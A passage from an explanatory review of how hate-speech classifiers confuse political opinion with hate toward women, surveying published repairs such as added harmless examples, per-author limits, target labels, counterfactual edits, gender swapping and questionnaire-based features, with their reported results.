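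Moderation also affects these counts, because researchers usually see only the posts that remain. *Clicks, comments, consequences* notes this about its own figures, and *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) describes its 1.85 million comments as "surviving" discourse. If a platform had removed more of one political side's harmless comments than the other's, that side would look quieter than it was, and perhaps more or less hateful.

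For hate toward women, the concern is most relevant to a study of Discord, a chat platform where users gather in communities called servers. *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Buzelin, Malaquias and colleagues, 2025) covers over 30 million messages from 81 political servers and measures hate with a trained classifier. It reports that sexism increased on Republican servers after Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate.

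Sexism may have increased. But Republicans were now running against a woman, so even their harmless criticism of the Democrats would have mentioned a woman more often. A classifier that responded to criticism of Democrats, or to mentions of women, would have counted more sexism even without a real increase.

The invented classifier from the crossed sentence test shows how large such an effect could be. It flags 37% of harmless posts that oppose left-wing policies and 3% of other harmless posts. Among hateful posts, it flags 94% of those that oppose such policies and 41% of the rest. Suppose 1% of posts are hateful throughout a campaign, but the share opposing left-wing policies rises from 10% to 40% among both hateful and harmless posts. The classifier would then flag 17.1% of posts instead of 6.8%, even though hateful posts were no more common. Researchers can check for this by having people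 label a random sample of posts from each period, including posts the classifier did not flag.

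## Attempts to repair the classifiers

Relabelling a sample by hand can correct a statistic, but it doesn't change the classifier. Researchers have tried to repair classifiers by altering the training data or the model. Judging a repair requires knowing whether the classifier still responds to the correlated construct and how much accuracy it lost.

### Adding harmless posts

The most direct repair is to add harmless training examples that contain whatever the classifier wrongly treats as a sign of hate. Dixon, Li and colleagues tried this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), on a classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments that gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the comments were toxic, as in the test set, then nearly 60% of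 the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

For each overrepresented identity term, the researchers added passages from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share of the texts containing it matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. In total, they added 4,620 passages to the 127,820 comments. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages instead.

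| Training data | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on sentences with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With passages containing identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The repair slightly improved the results on the identity sentences with almost no downside, and adding more data alone, as in the control, did not have this effect. But the researchers chose the terms in advance and tested only for bias involving identity terms.

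Wiegand and colleagues proposed fixing the football problem in the same way, by adding random tweets that mention football, sport, commentators or announcers. They did not test this repair, and they warned that other misleading words would remain.

A team could also apply it to politics. In the invented audit table above, 120 of the 150 posts that oppose the left are hateful toward women (80%), compared with 33% of the other posts. Adding about 214 harmless posts that oppose the left would lower the 80% to 33% (120 of 364). The new posts should resemble the old ones in source and tone. If they all came from newspaper columns, the classifier could learn that newspaper prose is harmless and still flag political tweets.

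### Limiting posts per author

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete) tested whether classifiers had learned to recognise the few users who wrote most of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. When no user appeared in both the training and test data, two neural models that had seemed very accurate had F1 scores of only 23.5 and 6.7 on hateful tweets.

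To repair the dataset, the researchers kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class. This left few hateful tweets, so they added some from another Twitter dataset. They then trained both models on the new data and tested them on HatEval.

| Model and training data | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged | F1 on hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original data | 12.5% | 4.1% | 21.1 |
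| First model, repaired data | 64.4% | 57.6% | 52.8 |
| Second model, original data | 13.2% | 6.5% | 21.6 |
| Second model, repaired data | 87.3% | 67.5% | 62.3 |

A program that flagged every HatEval tweet would have an F1 of 59, because 42% of the tweets are hateful. The first repaired model scores below that and the second only slightly above it. Both find more hate largely because they flag far more tweets, although Arango and colleagues present the higher F1 as a substantial improvement.

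The trial also can't separate the effect of limiting posts per author from that of the added tweets. Because all the added tweets were hateful, a model could have learned to flag anything that resembled the second dataset. The limit is still a sensible precaution, but this experiment is weak evidence that it makes a classifier more valid.

### Labelling the target as well as the hate

If annotators record whom a post is about, a model can learn to predict both the target and the hate. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained a neural network on 1.8 million news comments to predict toxicity and mentions of nine identities, such as "female", "black" and "muslim". Only about 405,000 comments had identity labels, so another model labeled the rest.

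Training minimised the following loss, added up over all comments:

loss = weight × (0.6 × toxicity error + 0.4 × sum of identity errors)

Harmless comments that mentioned an identity had a weight of 3, and all other comments had a weight of 1. F1 rose to 0.71, from 0.66 for the best models trained on toxicity alone. The network also became better at scoring harmless comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people below toxic comments that mentioned no such group.

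The extra weight might explain much of this improvement, because it penalised the errors the researchers wanted to reduce. Target labels may not be enough by themselves. If political posts are more often hateful in the training data, using politics to predict hate still lowers the first error term in the formula, even if the model also learns to label politics correctly. Vaidya and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is "not flexible when new or hidden identities appear".

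Political targets are also harder to predict. *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) trained models on 39,565 comments that annotators had labeled with the groups each comment was directed at or about, including political ones. The best model had an F1 between 0.70 and 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, but did worse on politics, which was less common in the data. It more often missed political targets than flagged them where there were none.

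Sachdeva and colleagues did not test whether these labels improve a hate classifier. But their annotators labeled supportive comments as well as hateful ones, and a team needs both kinds of label to find out whether politics predicts hate in its data.

### Training on minimally edited pairs

The minimally edited messages that Samory and colleagues used as a test can also serve as training data, so that a classifier learns from both the sexist and the harmless version of a message. For example, one editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". Since the word "sport" now appears under both labels, it no longer helps to predict sexism.

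In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced half of the non-sexist training posts with edited messages, keeping the total number of posts the same. A BERT model's average F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on posts from the original collection but rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on a different sexism dataset. In a logistic regression trained without the edited messages, "football" was among the 20 strongest features. When the edited messages were included, the top features had fewer such topic words and more words for women and men.

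The increase in gender words is a mixed result. Sen and colleagues count them as core features of sexism, but mentioning women is not sexist. About 79% of the edits changed a gender word, as in the sport example, where only the word "Females" distinguishes the sexist version. A classifier could learn from such pairs that the word itself is a sign of sexism.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found in a later study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, that false positives did rise. They tested classifiers on tweets containing gender words or other identity terms and on HateCheck. The table shows the results for BERT without and with edited training data.

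| Construct and test | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful or sexist posts missed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets with gender words | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Hate speech, tweets with identity terms | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |

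In the first three rows, the classifier found more sexism or hate but also wrongly flagged more harmless posts. This is partly because it flagged more posts overall. On the tweets with gender words, the share flagged rose from about 27% to 53%. A higher threshold would undo some of the increase in false positives, but the classifier would then miss more sexism. F1 rose in every row, so anyone looking only at F1 would have missed the problem.

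The exception in the last row is probably due to the kind of edits in the training data. For hate speech, 55% of the edits changed emotional words, for example from hatred to praise, and only 23% changed an identity term. The classifier trained on them correctly labeled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. The researchers recommend mixing different kinds of edits.

Editing posts by hand is expensive, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, used three language models instead. Two of the researchers checked 600 of the edits and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had failed to reverse the label. One model changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a stereotype. ChatGPT did better, failing on 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. Current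 models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but people still need to check a sample, because each mistake labels a sexist or hateful post as harmless in the training data, or the reverse.

To separate hate from politics, the editor would have to remove the hate toward women and keep the opposition to the left. "Women are disgusting, and the wealth tax is a mistake" could become "Women are on the panel, and the wealth tax is a mistake". Editors are usually told only to make a small change that reverses the label, so they may also remove the political content, depending on the editor and the post. If they often did, the classifier would learn from the pairs to treat political content as a sign of hate.

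### Changing the word vectors and swapping genders

An early set of repairs comes from Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They trained small neural networks on an extended version of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets. Some of the networks labelled "You are a good woman" sexist. The researchers tried three remedies:

- They replaced the word vectors with debiased ones. The debiasing method finds a direction g that separates words such as "he" and "she", then removes that component from the vector v of a word that should be neutral: v − (v · g)g.
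- They added a copy of the training tweets with male and female words swapped and the labels unchanged.
- They first trained the network on 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general, a larger collection with less gender bias, and then on the sexist tweets.

They tested the networks on 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, half of them offensive. The table gives the results for one type of network, a GRU. The gap is the difference in error rate between sentences about women and sentences about men.

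| Change | AUC on original tweets | AUC on paired sentences | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 25.4 points | 30.1 points |
| Debiased vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27.0 points | 27.4 points |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Debiased vectors and swapping | 0.873 | 0.667 | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Larger corpus first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 18.1 points | 24.1 points |
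| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 5.9 points | 8.1 points |

Debiased vectors alone barely helped, and they widened both gaps in another type of network. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) reports a similar problem in an occupation classifier. Standard debiasing could make the classifier's gender bias worse because the altered vectors gave it a clearer signal of gender.

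Using debiased vectors and swapping together almost closed the gaps between genders, but the network was still poor at telling offensive sentences from harmless ones (AUC 0.667). Training on the larger corpus raised the AUC much more. That corpus covers general abuse, as do many of the test sentences ("I hate women" and "I hate men" both count as offensive), so the network may have improved at detecting abuse rather than sexism.

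Gender swapping also changes the construct. If "Women are disgusting" is labeled hateful, the swapped copy trains the classifier to flag "Men are disgusting" as well, which is wrong if the classifier is meant to detect only hate toward women. Swapping leaves the rest of each tweet unchanged, so a sexist tweet about football becomes two tweets about football labeled "sexist". Swapping left-wing and right-wing terms might make a classifier flag criticism of both sides equally, without teaching it that criticism is harmless.

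### Building a classifier from attitude questionnaires

Przyłuska and Biesaga (2026), in *Employing Neo-Psychometric Natural Language Processing in Classification of Anti-Trans Social Media Posts*, limited what the classifier could learn from. They took 70 statements from questionnaires that psychologists had validated. Of these, 24 measure attitudes toward transgender people, 22 measure sexism, and 24 measure beliefs about whether gender is fixed by biology or shaped by society.

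A small language model turns each post and each questionnaire statement into a list of 384 numbers. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a similarity score, which is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. The program reverses the sign of the score for statements that express the opposite attitude. An ordinary classifier then takes each post's scores as input and learns which combinations indicate transphobia.

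The researchers tested the method on a dataset of 3,509 posts, 43% of them transphobic. In a single run, their best version had an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for DeBERTa, a larger language model trained directly on the posts. Its precision was 0.81 against DeBERTa's 0.89, so about 19% of its flags were wrong instead of 11%. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, its precision fell to 0.75 and its F1 to 0.76, close to the F1 of 0.77 that a simple logistic regression achieved in earlier work.

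The program lets researchers see which attitudes a flag depends on, and it runs on an ordinary laptop processor. Przyłuska and Biesaga recommend it where theory and explanation matter more than the highest accuracy. They caution that it is too early to tell how well the program reduces bias, and that its scores may partly reflect how much a post sounds like a questionnaire.

The researchers also checked one correlated feature, the word "transgender", which was much more common in the transphobic posts (895 occurrences) than in the others (152) and appears in all 24 statements about transgender people. When they removed those statements, average accuracy stayed at 0.78 to 0.79. They take this as support for the theory behind the remaining statements, that sexism and fixed ideas about gender are roots of transphobia.

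Another possible explanation for the result is that the similarity scores still reflect how much a post talks about gender. Words for men and women were also distributed unevenly between the two classes, and many of the remaining statements are about men and women. A test on harmless posts that discuss gender would help distinguish these explanations.

A version for hate toward women would have a more direct problem with political opinions, because some statements in the sexism questionnaire concern feminists and hiring policies. A post that calmly opposes such a policy could score as similar to those statements. Using validated statements makes the construct explicit but does not guarantee that the similarity scores measure it.

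### What remains after one feature is removed

A correlated construct usually shows up in many features. In an invented example, 60% of the posts that oppose the left name a party, 50% name a policy and 40% use a political hashtag, independently of one another. A classifier could recognise 88% of these posts by at least one of these features (1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the team deletes all party names, the classifier could still recognise 70% (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). During training, the weight that party names would have received can shift to policies and hashtags.

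Removing topic words from Waseem and Hovy's data lowered F1, but researchers could not conclude from this that the topic was gone. Adversarial training has a similar limit, since the law school model still encoded some information about race afterward. A team therefore has to test the repaired classifier on posts that contain the correlated construct, even after thoroughly removing the features the team knows about.

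### Why a repair for women may not help with politics

None of these trials tested whether a repaired classifier flags harmless political opinions. Most of the repairs also require someone to identify the problem first.

| Repair | What the team must name in advance | What the researchers tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless texts (Dixon and colleagues) | Identity terms | Sentences with identity terms |
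| Limiting posts per author (Arango and colleagues) | Nothing | New authors and another dataset |
| Labelling targets (Vaidya and colleagues) | Nine identities | Comments about those identities |
| Edited pairs (Sen and colleagues) | Only the construct | Posts with gender words or identity terms |
| Gender swapping (Park and colleagues) | Male and female words | Sentences about women and men |
| Questionnaire statements (Przyłuska and Biesaga) | The relevant attitudes | The same posts, without 24 of the statements |

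Limiting the number of posts per author and training on edited pairs are the most promising repairs when a classifier relies on a political stance that nobody listed. If a few prolific users supply most of the political hate, a limit reduces their influence whatever their politics. Edited pairs reduced the importance of "football" although nobody had listed the word, and they could do the same for politics if the editors left the political content unchanged.

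A repair aimed only at a named group can strengthen a correlation the team has not listed. Suppose the team with the audit table notices that its classifier flags harmless mentions of women, and adds 400 harmless posts about women, none of them political. The hateful share falls from 33% to 22% (280 of 1,250) among posts that do not oppose the left and stays at 80% among posts that do. Opposition to the left is now a stronger sign of hate, although a test with sentences about women might show an improvement.

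Something similar can happen with a prompt. Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to theirs, and it widened one model's gap for immigrants.
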